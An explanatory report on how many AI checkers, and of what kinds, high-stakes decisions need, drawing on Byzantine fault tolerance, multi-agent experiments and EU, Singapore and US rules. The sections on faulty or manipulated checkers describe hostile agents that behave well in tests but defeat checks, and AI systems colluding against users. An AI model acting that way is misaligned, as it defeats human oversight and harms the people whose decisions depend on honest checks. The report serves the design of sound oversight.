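Some experiments on voting, debate and mixed panels included medical questions, but these had answer keys and did not involve treating patients. A study by Sanchez and colleagues, which Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe, is closer to practice. Its system combined several models' sometimes conflicting medication recommendations into one decision. The system was more accurate and more stable than other ways of combining models, but this comparison doesn't show whether it beat its best member or a doctor.

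A diagnosis can also involve two kinds of work. Interpreting a complete set of test results resembles answering a knowledge question, which several checkers can do separately. Deciding which test to order next is sequential, because each result changes what the doctor needs to know. Kim and colleagues say their findings still need testing in medical triage. Until then, the case for separate opinions followed by a doctor's review rests on exam questions and on reasoning from other fields.

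### Lending

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) tested chains of up to 50 agents on 32 real credit applications. The first three agents in each chain saw the application. The rest saw only reports from earlier agents, and the last agent decided whether to approve the application, deny it or refer it to a person. For comparison, a conventional statistical model had approved 10 of the applications, denied 12 and referred 10.

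| Model | Agents | Approved | Denied | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 3 | 7 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 0 | 19 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50 | 0 | 30 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 31 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 0 | 2 | 30 |

With 50 agents, each model gave 30 of the 32 applicants the same verdict, though that verdict differed between the two models. The single agents were no better, since they approved almost everyone. Han measured how consistently the systems repeated their verdicts, not whether applicants repaid their loans. But the counts still limit how well the chains could have done, since at most 14 of the smaller model's 32 verdicts with 50 agents could match the statistical model's.

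A chain of summaries is risky because, according to information theory, information lost at one handoff can't be recovered from later summaries. If each handoff preserves at most a share η of the information about the applicant, then at most ηᵐ remains after m handoffs. With η at 0.8, five handoffs leave no more than 33%. If an early summary leaves out a detail about overtime pay, later agents can't recover it. The experiment doesn't prove that this loss caused the uniform verdicts, because longer chains also had more agents and longer prompts. Both models in the experiment were very small, but the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5 also gave less varied verdicts in its longest chain when tested on invented financial cases.

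The 80.8% gain on financial analysis is not evidence about lending either, because those agents researched companies rather than approving loans. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that do a related task, checking the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The system settles about four in five cases on the same day, whereas manual processing took several days. This result demonstrates speed but does not compare patterns. The agents also kept asking some customers for unnecessary checks because they were still retrieving an outdated policy.

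### Incident response

Drammeh (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response*, reports results that seem to strongly favor using several agents. The system had to recommend a fix after a new version of a login service started to fail. One arrangement asked a model for the diagnosis, the repair plan and the risks in a single prompt, and the other used three prompts in sequence. The three-prompt version gave usable recommendations in all 116 trials, compared with two of 115 for the single prompt.

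However, every trial used the same incident and the same small model, TinyLlama, which has about one billion parameters. The known solution was to return to version 2.3.0, and software scored the answers by looking for commands and version numbers and counting words in common with that solution. In the prompts that Drammeh prints, only the three-prompt system receives that version number. That system also got the same score in every trial, even though the model's randomness was switched on. The advantage may therefore come more from the information supplied and the format of the answer than from the number of agents.

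More varied tests are less encouraging. On Kim and colleagues' command-line tasks, which include system administration, the coordinator lowered success from 34.4% to 27.8%. For approving a single action, such as restarting a job, the best comparison is the experiment by Zheng, Li and colleagues, in which giving the second checker its own data source helped more than changing its model. An operations team would probably do better to have one agent investigate and another check the current state of the system before any change that is hard to reverse.

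### Code review

Software teams can run a program instead of relying only on opinions about it. In Shu's study, using some of the official tests to settle close votes made the panel more accurate, but the panel's best model was still more accurate on its own. For faults that tests don't cover, Song's planted-error experiment supports a second review by a strong model, whether or not that model comes from another company.

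Reliable tests also make it easier to divide the work. *WybeCoder* (2026) generates programs along with proofs of correctness that a machine can check. One version splits the problem into subgoals. A machine can verify each piece, so a mistake in one is less likely to spread unnoticed. With GPT-5, giving this version more model calls was better than starting a second independent attempt, up to a budget of about 1,200 calls. When agents worked in sequence, this was true only up to about 22 calls.

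Without this kind of verification, splitting the work among agents gained nothing. In a test by Kim and colleagues, the best multi-agent arrangement fixed 51.1% of real software bugs, and the single agent fixed 52.2%. The test did not measure how well agents review code.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe a commercial data-analysis system with more than 50 agents, in which critics can veto plans, code and charts. They report that in 522 sessions with real users, the system caught over 90% of errors before users saw them, at an added cost of 38.6%. The figures come from the company that built the system, so they are better read as evidence that critics with a veto can work than as proof that they beat a simpler arrangement.

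### Contested values

In some decisions, people disagree about the goal itself. A lender, for example, might have to decide how much extra risk to accept to help first-time buyers. No tool can check the answer, and agreement among checkers may only reflect a shared convention. Even the 32 models that Li, Yu and Li tested reproduced the spread of human opinion no better than a handful of people would. A panel can bring out arguments and show where models differ, but it is a poor substitute for consulting the people the decision affects. This is an inference from labelling tasks, since none of the experiments above tested decisions about contested values.

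### Matching the pattern to the decision

Many decisions have more than one of these features. For a mortgage, a lender might use a program to test the arithmetic, separate checkers to judge the evidence and a person to set the lending policy.

| Feature of the decision | Pattern the evidence favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It splits into independent parts | A coordinator that assigns the parts, and one checker that sees the whole file | Moderate for doing the work (large gains on one benchmark); weak for checking it |
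| A tool can check it | Run the tool first, and use AI checkers for what it can't test | Fairly strong in software; moderate for other actions on computer systems |
| It takes a long sequence of steps | One worker, and a separate checker that reads the original evidence early and before important actions | Moderate against dividing the steps; weak for the checker, which Wang and colleagues did not try out |
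| It has a right answer, but doesn't split and no tool can check it | Separate votes by similarly accurate models, if they beat the best single checker | Moderate on test questions; weak in medicine and lending |
| It depends on contested values | People decide, and AI checkers supply arguments and point out disagreements | Weak and indirect |

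## What if a checker is faulty, biased or manipulated?

A checker might apply last year's lending rules, favour one group of applicants, or approve whatever an attacker wants. The number of checkers a lender needs depends on whether such failures happen at random or when they would do the most harm.

### Random errors and hostile members

Suppose nine checkers vote by majority, and each is right on 80% of files, independently of the others. The table shows what happens when some of them fail.

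| State of the panel | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| All nine work normally | 98.0% |
| Two vote at random, as if tossing a coin | 94.5% |
| Two vote wrongly on every file | 85.2% |
| Four vote wrongly on every file | 32.8% |

Two hostile checkers always vote wrong, so three mistakes among the other seven are enough to lose the vote. Two random voters do less damage because they sometimes cancel each other out or happen to be right. To get back to 98%, the lender would need 17 checkers, including the two hostile ones. If four of the nine are hostile, the honest checkers still have a majority, but all five have to be right.

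A member that deliberately tries to defeat the checks may behave well in tests, so its past accuracy is weak evidence of what it will do on real decisions. Engineers therefore usually handle hostile failures by assuming that at most f members are bad and working out what the group can guarantee whatever those members do.

### Three thresholds

Suppose a loan needs k approvals from n checkers, of which f are hostile and the rest always vote correctly. The hostile checkers can approve a bad loan by themselves if f is at least k. They can block a good one if there are fewer than k honest checkers. Preventing both requires k to be at least f + 1 and at most n − f, so n must be at least 2f + 1.

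A lender that worries only about bad approvals could use just f + 1 checkers and require all of them to approve, but a single hostile checker could then block every loan.

Both results rely on ordinary software to receive the votes and count them correctly. Without a trusted counter, the members must agree by sending each other messages, and a hostile member can tell different members different things. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) proved that such a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f hostile ones.

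"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order. A commander and two lieutenants can't achieve this if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant is ordered to attack, but the second says he was ordered to retreat. If the second is lying, the first must obey the commander and attack. If the commander is the traitor and sent them different orders, the first lieutenant sees the same messages, so he must attack then too. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

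A commander and three lieutenants can still reach agreement among the loyal generals if one of the four is a traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order it received, then follows the majority of the three orders. If one lieutenant lies about a loyal commander's order, each of the others still has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants exchange their orders honestly, so they all have the same list and make the same decision.

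| What the group must guarantee | Members needed | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bad approvals, though one hostile member can block everything | f + 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| No bad approvals and no wrongful blocking, with a trusted vote count | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Agreement through unsigned messages, with no trusted count | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

The last result assumes that messages arrive unaltered and that members know who sent each one and notice if one is missing. Lamport and colleagues also show that unforgeable signatures remove the need for 3f + 1 members, because a commander who signs two conflicting orders is easy to expose. A lender can usually have ordinary software count the votes, so 2f + 1 is the more relevant figure for a voting panel.

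### Why copies of one model break the assumptions

All three thresholds assume that the members outside the hostile group do their job correctly. Lamport and colleagues point out that their method can only ensure that every member uses the same input, and can't correct a meaningless one. If the payslip is forged, the checkers may all agree and still be wrong.

Engineers often justify a small f by assuming that members fail independently, an assumption that *System on Chip Rejuvenation in the Wake of Persistent Attacks* (2023) describes as underlying such systems. The theorems require only that no more than f members fail, and they hold even if the hostile members conspire. But any limit is hard to justify when the members are copies of one model, because a file that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. The number of failed members can then jump from none to all.

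*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a panel whose members all identify themselves properly, follow the voting rules and answer on time. Because they share a model, a prompt or evidence, they still approve a change that gives a software account too much access to a live system. The paper therefore adds two quantities to f. The first, e, is the maximum number of rule-following members that might approve the same bad proposal. The second, u, is the maximum number that might fail to give a usable approval to a good one.

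We can add these to the earlier count. Preventing bad approvals now requires k to be at least f + e + 1, and letting good proposals through requires k to be at most n − f − u. The panel therefore needs

n ≥ 2f + e + u + 1

If f is 1, e is 2 and u is 1, the lender needs six checkers and four approvals. If the honest checkers are all copies of one model and share a blind spot, e grows with the size of the panel, so no number of checkers is enough.

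In a second paper, *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), He and Yu calculate the smallest number of sources whose failure could compromise a decision. Suppose a loan needs approval from three of five checkers, and three of them rely on the same payslip. The number is one, because a single forged payslip can mislead all three and release the loan. Using a different model for each checker doesn't change this. Adding two more checkers doesn't either if the loan still needs only three approvals, because the original three can still release it. To raise the number, the lender has to change the evidence or the approval rule.

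This method counts only the sources that the lender has listed, and it assumes that a bad source will fool every checker it reaches. He and Yu tested the calculation in simulations, not with real models. But the method's emphasis on evidence fits the experiment by Zheng, Li and colleagues, in which a separate data source reduced false acceptance more than a different model did.

### Can language models reach agreement?

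Language models don't reliably follow the kind of procedure these theorems assume. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of agents an easy task. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to agree on one of the starting numbers. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number.

Even with no hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of 16 succeeded less often than groups of four (33.3% versus 46.6%). Warning Qwen3-14B that hostile agents might be present reduced its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none.

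The researchers then added one to four hostile agents to a group of eight honest ones. The hostile agents mostly prevented agreement and rarely led the group to an invalid number. In a mortgage panel, such agents would cause delays more often than bad approvals, at least with these small models and this kind of attack.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports a much more favourable result. On school mathematics problems, language-model agents maintained consensus with up to six malicious members, or 85.7% of the group. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an agent can solve a mathematics problem again and ignore peers that are wrong, whereas a general can't check whether the commander really said "attack". Checkers are in a similar position to these agents when they can verify a payslip with the employer, but not when they have to trust another checker's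 summary.

More communication between agents can help or hurt. *ResMAS* (2026) found that when agents fail at random, teams with more agents and more links between them are more resilient. But links also spread a hostile agent's messages. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) observes that an agent can't tell which of its neighbours' messages are trustworthy, and proposes designing the links so that hostile agents have less influence.

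### Which teams withstand a faulty agent?

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent at a time unreliable in six existing multi-agent systems. They either inserted mistakes into the agent's messages or rewrote its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes. The systems, which had two to five agents and ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, wrote programs, solved trick mathematics questions, translated sentences and judged which of two answers was better. Scores ranged from 0 to 100.

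| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Agents discuss the task under a higher-level agent | 5.5 points |
| Flat | Agents talk to one another with no leader | 10.5 points |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 points |

The ranking was the same for both models and both ways of introducing mistakes. The size of the hierarchical loss is less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives it as 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods. Losses also varied by task, averaging 22.6 points for programming but only 4.7 for translation.

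Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same question. The advantage may come from having alternatives rather than from hierarchy. The main tests also never made the higher-level agent faulty. In a separate programming test on two of the flat and linear systems, a fault in the agent that assigned the work did more damage than a fault in the agent that carried it out. A faulty coordinator could therefore be worse than a faulty checker.

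Checking repaired most of the damage. In one linear system, subtle mistakes reduced the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. Telling every agent to challenge the work it received raised the score to 70.7, while adding an inspector that corrected messages, and was never the faulty agent, raised it to 74.4. Using both raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

In a newer study, flat teams did best and hierarchical ones did no better than linear ones. For *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages in teams using DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, for example by deleting messages, delaying them or removing part of their content. Flat teams completed 53.0% of the disrupted tasks, compared with 3.3% for linear teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

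The two studies use "flat" and "hierarchical" differently. Zhou and colleagues' "flat" team is a chain with an extra route that takes the worker's evidence directly to the final decision-maker. Their "hierarchical" team has one supervisor and one worker, so the supervisor has no second answer to compare. Most of the faults in the main experiment occurred at the last handoff of evidence, which only the flat team could bypass. The extra route raised success by about 66 percentage points when a message disappeared at that handoff, but the difference was less than one point when the fault came before the routes separated.

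The two studies are compatible, because in both, the teams that did best gave the final decision-maker another way to discover that something was wrong. But Zhou and colleagues tested broken messages rather than faulty agents, so their study doesn't replicate Huang and colleagues' experiment. A third study, by Jia and colleagues, compared three structures. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), designs with feedback loops neutralised more than 40% of the faults that made a linear system collapse, and stronger models were not always more robust.

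Zhou and colleagues also found that 20.7% of the failures they could fully trace gave no immediate warning. The share was 76.2% when a message lost part of its evidence but still looked valid, as when a mortgage summary leaves out a debt. In one test, software that checked for missing evidence and fetched it again restored success in all 18 runs, but in none when the same fault also affected the replacement.

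### k-oversight

The voting thresholds concern how many members can outvote others, whereas Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, ask how many agents could each have prevented a harmful outcome alone. They call an agent responsible for a harm if, at some point before it occurred, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. A process has k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for every possible harmful outcome.

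Their main example has three lakes and six factories. Each factory must dump one load of pollutant into one of the two lakes beside it, and they act one after another. Each lake has four factories beside it, and its fish die only if all four dump there. An AI agent that controls all six factories can always avoid this by spreading the loads evenly. It alone is therefore responsible if any fish die, so the process has only one-oversight.

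Now suppose three agents share control. Red has factories 1 and 4, Amber has 2 and 5, and Green has 3 and 6. After the first three loads, there are two possibilities:

- Each lake has one load. Only two of the remaining factories adjoin any given lake, so no lake can reach four.
- One lake has two loads. The two remaining factories beside it belong to different agents, and either agent can save the fish by using its other lake.

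Two agents are enough to ensure that, if fish die, either could have prevented it. If Pink controls the first three factories and Purple controls the last three, either agent can put one load in each lake. The other agent can then add at most two loads to any lake, so no lake receives more than three.

Mohsen and Naumov prove this in general. If any division of control over a process provides k-oversight, some division among only k agents does too. The proof ranks each decision point by the smallest number of agents responsible on any path from there to harm. Harm has rank 0. One step can lower the rank by at most 1, and every decision point has a step that doesn't lower it. With k-oversight, the starting rank is at least k, so any path to harm must pass through ranks k, k − 1 and so on down to 1. The proof then assigns each of k agents all the points of a different rank from 1 to k. Each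 agent can always refuse to take the step down, so any one of them can prevent the harm. An efficient algorithm can determine whether such a division exists and, if so, find it.

The theorem does not mean that k checkers are enough to make good decisions, because an agent may be able to prevent harm but not notice it coming. If two checkers can each block a loan, both count as responsible for a bad approval, even if they are copies of one model and the same forgery fools both. Mohsen and Naumov describe two-oversight as a defence against one rogue agent, but it works only if the other agent recognises the danger and acts.

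This is different from accuracy, as simultaneous majority voting shows. If all three members vote for a harmful action, none is responsible by this definition, because changing one vote would still leave a majority of two. A chain in which each of three checkers can block the action has three-oversight, but it isn't necessarily better at recognising bad loans.

### Can advisers with different biases serve a user well?

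A biased checker need not be useless if other checkers have different biases. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study a user who consults several AI advisers, each with its own goals. They do not assume that any adviser shares the user's goals. They assume only that some weighted combination of the advisers' goals comes close to them. If u(a, y) is the value to the user of action a when the state of the world is y, and Uᵢ(a, y) is its value to adviser i, the condition is

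|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every a and y. Here k is the number of advisers, the weights w can't be negative, c is a constant and ε is a small error.

In the paper's example, a doctor consults models from rival drug companies. Each model wants the patient to recover but also favours its own company's drug. If every relevant company takes part, these biases cancel out in the average.

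The paper proves that competition can then serve the doctor about as well as a perfectly aligned adviser. In one version, the doctor talks to all the models. If a perfectly aligned adviser could have enabled the doctor to find the best treatment, the doctor also finds it in every equilibrium. An equilibrium is a situation in which no company could gain by changing only its own model. In another version, the doctor tests each model and then uses only the best one, which is closer to what a lender could do when choosing a checker.

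Collina and colleagues also used 100 versions of a language-model prompt to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted combination was much closer to the target judgments than any single version, but the target came from another language-model prompt, not from people. A second test used people's average film ratings as the target and had similar results. In both tests, finding the best combination required knowing the target.

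The main objection is that the advisers may share a bias. Suppose each company's model adds 0.3 to the value of its own drug, and the doctor can also prescribe nothing.

| Treatment | Value to the patient | Value to model A | Value to model B | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's drug | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Company B's drug | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| No drug | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

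The average ranks the two drugs correctly, but it puts drug A above no drug, even though no drug is the best choice. Changing the weights can't fix all the rankings, because both companies gain from a prescription. Similarly, advisers from rival lenders might disagree about which mortgage to take but all favour borrowing. Models' errors are highly correlated, which is a reason to test for shared biases instead of assuming that biases cancel out.

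### Would the checkers collude?

Competition also fails if the advisers cooperate against the user. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adapted from an earlier report, Eric Drexler argues that designers can make this very difficult, even for superintelligent systems. According to Drexler, collusion is easier under these conditions:

- there are few actors;
- it can succeed without everyone's participation;
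- the actors have similar histories and goals;
- they can communicate freely;
- they make repeated decisions and can observe one another's actions;
- they all know that these conditions hold.

The opposite conditions make it harder. Drexler recommends using many systems with different knowledge and roles, including critics whose job is to find fault with the others. Designers should restrict communication between systems and have each one make a single decision without remembering earlier ones. They often have practical reasons to do these things anyway, since competing proposals and varied critics also improve answers.

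The voting rule affects the second condition. If a loan needs three approvals out of five, three colluding checkers can get it released. If all five must approve, one honest checker that recognises the problem can stop it. Voting separately also gives checkers less opportunity to communicate than a debate does.

Drexler's argument is theoretical, and its conclusion depends on conditions that many real panels don't meet. For example, a lender might use three copies of one model, let them debate, and give them thousands of similar files. The copies would have the same history and knowledge even if they were given different job titles. Restricting their communication would not be enough either, because copies with the same flaw can approve the same bad loan without exchanging a message.

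## What do laws require now, and what happened where second checks were made compulsory?

None of the EU, Singaporean and US federal measures described here specifies how many AI checkers an organisation must use or how different they must be. The EU's AI Act sets the number of checkers for one kind of decision, but they must be people, and the rule doesn't apply until December 2027. There are too many national and sectoral laws to rule out an exception.

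### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Systems that assess creditworthiness are high-risk, so the duty will cover a lender's mortgage agents. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. The amount of oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

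*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a person must approve a decision in advance only if the risk that remains after other safeguards makes this necessary. A lender could use AI checkers to help its staff oversee decisions, but not to replace the staff, however many checkers it used.

The last paragraph of Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that compare faces in a crowd with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The reason, according to the Act's preamble, is that a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, the two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and an automatic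 log of the two verifications can be enough.

The rule sets the number of people who must check and requires them to check separately. It doesn't require them to use different evidence or methods, and it doesn't set a maximum error rate. Two people who compare the same blurred image with the same database photograph could easily make the same mistake.

The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the second person where a mistake would do the most harm.

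None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private lender could therefore keep using an older system for years without having to meet the requirements.

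### Standards without measurements

Article 14 states a goal and leaves the details to technical standards. Following these standards will be voluntary, but once the EU has officially listed one, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, most companies with systems on the high-risk list will assess their own compliance, and only biometric systems will require outside assessment. A lender would therefore assess itself, even if the standard for oversight is vague.

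The paper, from April 2026, argues that the standard's drafters lack the evidence they need to define effective oversight for a chain of agents whose intermediate results no person sees. Nobody has a validated method for determining whether oversight along such a chain is still proportionate to the risk, and researchers haven't published tested measures of how well people oversee several agents at once. The drafters are therefore, in the paper's words, "specifying requirements without the measurement infrastructure to verify compliance with them".

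Testing every possible sequence of actions is not a realistic substitute. An agent that chooses among k tools at each of n steps can follow up to kⁿ paths, so ten tools and six steps allow up to a million.

The paper asks for three kinds of work:

- technical research on where in a chain a person could usefully intervene, and how to guarantee that those points exist;
- a legal decision on whether Article 14 allows oversight through later audits;
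- experiments that measure how well people oversee groups of agents.

Most of the drafts were still confidential when the paper appeared, so its conclusions rest on their published scope and on the Act itself. Later versions may have filled some of the gaps. The European Union gave delay in the standards as one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The law that postponed them also adds "Agentic AI" to a list of technologies that outside assessors can apply to cover. This affects who may assess such a system, but not how many checkers it needs.

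### Guidance in Singapore and the United States

Singapore has chosen guidance over legal duties. In January 2026 its digital ministry, MDDI, announced a framework of recommended measures for organisations in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. It recommends human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that approval still works. For example, it suggests checking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond.

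The framework describes three arrangements of agents: a sequence, a supervisor with specialists, and a "swarm" whose members work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. It recommends matching the arrangement to the task, which agrees with the experiments on different kinds of work. It does not recommend how many checkers a lender should use.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a programme to develop standards for AI agents, described in its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*. The programme does not impose duties on lenders. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three parts as industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agents' security and identity. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the early work was mostly information-gathering, including meetings with the finance, health and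 education sectors and a concept paper on how to identify and authorise agents.

| Measure | Status | Number or kind of checkers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general oversight | Legal duty, from December 2027 or August 2028 | People must be able to oversee the system; no number |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Legal duty, from December 2027, with exceptions | At least two people |
| European standards for the AI Act | Voluntary, with a legal benefit for companies that follow them | No validated method for judging oversight of several agents (April 2026) |
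| Singapore's framework | Guidance | No number; the arrangement depends on the task |
| NIST's initiative | Programme to develop standards | None set |
| US FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Outside verifiers for the largest AI developers, not checkers of individual decisions |

### How decisions that pass every check can form an unlawful pattern

Most of the arrangements described so far check one decision at a time, but some legal duties concern the overall pattern of decisions, which a checker that sees only one mortgage file can't assess.

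de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, give an example from lending. They work at the bank Santander's AI laboratory. Their simulation has two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy, but one group has "thin files", meaning short credit records, so estimates of its creditworthiness are less certain. Each lending component subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

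score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

The number λ measures how cautious the component is. Suppose λ is 0.3, a loan requires a score of 0.50, and two applicants both have an estimated creditworthiness of 0.60. The applicant with the long record has an uncertainty of 0.30, scores 0.51 and gets the loan. The applicant with the thin file has an uncertainty of 0.65, scores 0.405 and doesn't get it.

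The check on each component tests whether it treats applicants with the same score the same way, which it always does. But in a simulation with 200 components, the difference between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points with no failed checks. When the researchers added a monitor that restricted components whenever this difference exceeded 5 points, the difference stayed at about 5.2 points.

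The components were simple rules, not language models, and the researchers built the simulation so that the components' caution tended to increase over time. The monitor had immediate access to the true difference, and the researchers did not measure what the restrictions would cost a bank. The 41 points therefore can't be used to estimate the size of the problem at real lenders. A single component with a penalty for uncertainty would also approve fewer people with thin files, so the basic effect doesn't require several agents. The example mainly shows that a check for consistency between individual cases can miss a difference between groups.

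The size of the pattern alone does not determine whether it is unlawful. The 5-point limit is a setting in the simulation, not a legal threshold, and having a thin file is not itself a protected characteristic. Where the law prohibits discriminatory effects, the lender would be at legal risk if the refusals fell mainly on a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, and the lender could not justify its method.

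Agents can also break a rule together through the order of their actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives a conceptual example, not tested in an experiment, of a financial company that must keep its advisers' confidential information away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent acts within its own permissions, but the exchange can breach the barrier between advisers and traders. Like the lending simulation, this example suggests that if a law required several checks of each decision, someone would also need to examine the decisions together.

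### Two auditors for one set of accounts

France has required joint audits of some companies since 1966. Today a company that publishes consolidated accounts, which cover a parent and its subsidiaries, must appoint at least two auditors. They divide the work, review each other's part and sign one opinion. Denmark introduced a similar rule for listed companies in 1930 and abolished it in 2005.

*Joint Audit* (Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues, 2013), a review of earlier studies, found clearer evidence that joint audits raise costs than that they improve audit quality. *Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Fees?* (André, Broye and colleagues, 2016) found that French companies paid higher audit fees than comparable companies in Britain and Italy, without a matching improvement in the quality of their accounts. *Leaving a Joint Audit System* (Holm and Thinggaard, 2014)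 found that fees fell in the short term when Danish companies moved to one auditor, but only where one of the two previous auditors had done most of the work.

Audit quality is hard to measure in these studies. Researchers often use abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments larger or smaller than a statistical model predicts. These may be a sign that managers are manipulating profits. A second auditor might prevent a rare fraud without changing this measure much.

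A second auditor can also make an audit worse. In *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) show with a mathematical model that when a large firm and a small one share an audit, each may rely on the other's effort. Supporters of joint audits also want to help smaller firms enter a market that four firms dominate.

Joint auditors mostly examine different parts of the accounts, so they are more like agents that each check part of a mortgage file than a panel whose members all review the whole file and vote. A law requiring two AI checkers would have to specify whether both must examine the whole case.

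### Two nurses for one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Safety guidance often recommends an independent check, in which the second nurse works out the right drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer.

In *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these.

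| What happened when a double check was compulsory | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Second nurse had information from the first that could influence the check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses almost always brought in a second person as required, but that person hardly ever checked independently. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a compulsory double check, but the difference was not significant, and the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

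When nurses double-checked a dose without being required to, the odds of an error were 29% lower. That may be because they chose the cases where a second look was most useful, or because more careful nurses were more likely to ask for one. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works.

Other research doesn't settle whether double checks reduce medication errors. *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of those three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often staff followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

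Under the AI Act, a log can serve as the record of two verifications, but it would have the same weakness if it showed only two names and two approvals. AI checkers have an advantage because software can hide the first verdict from the second checker and record that it did so. The checks would then be separate, though two copies of one model would still tend to make the same mistakes.

### Engineered diversity in reactors and aircraft

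Nuclear regulators require diversity because identical backups can fail together. On February 25, 1983, both circuit breakers that should have shut down a reactor at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to respond to an automatic signal. They had the same design, and the same part had stuck in each. Operators shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute. The automatic shutdown had also failed three days earlier, but no one realised it at the time.

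In 1984 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a rule for this kind of failure. The rule requires, among other things, that pressurised water reactors have equipment that starts the emergency water supply and stops the turbine if the normal shutdown system fails. This equipment, from the sensors' output to the devices that carry out the action, must be diverse from the shutdown system.

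The NRC's guidance *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) also distinguishes diversity of design, equipment, function, people, signals and software. Signal diversity means detecting the same danger through different measurements, such as temperature and pressure. For a mortgage panel, the equivalent would be checking income with the employer as well as on the payslip. This kind of change helped most in the experiment by Zheng, Li and colleagues.

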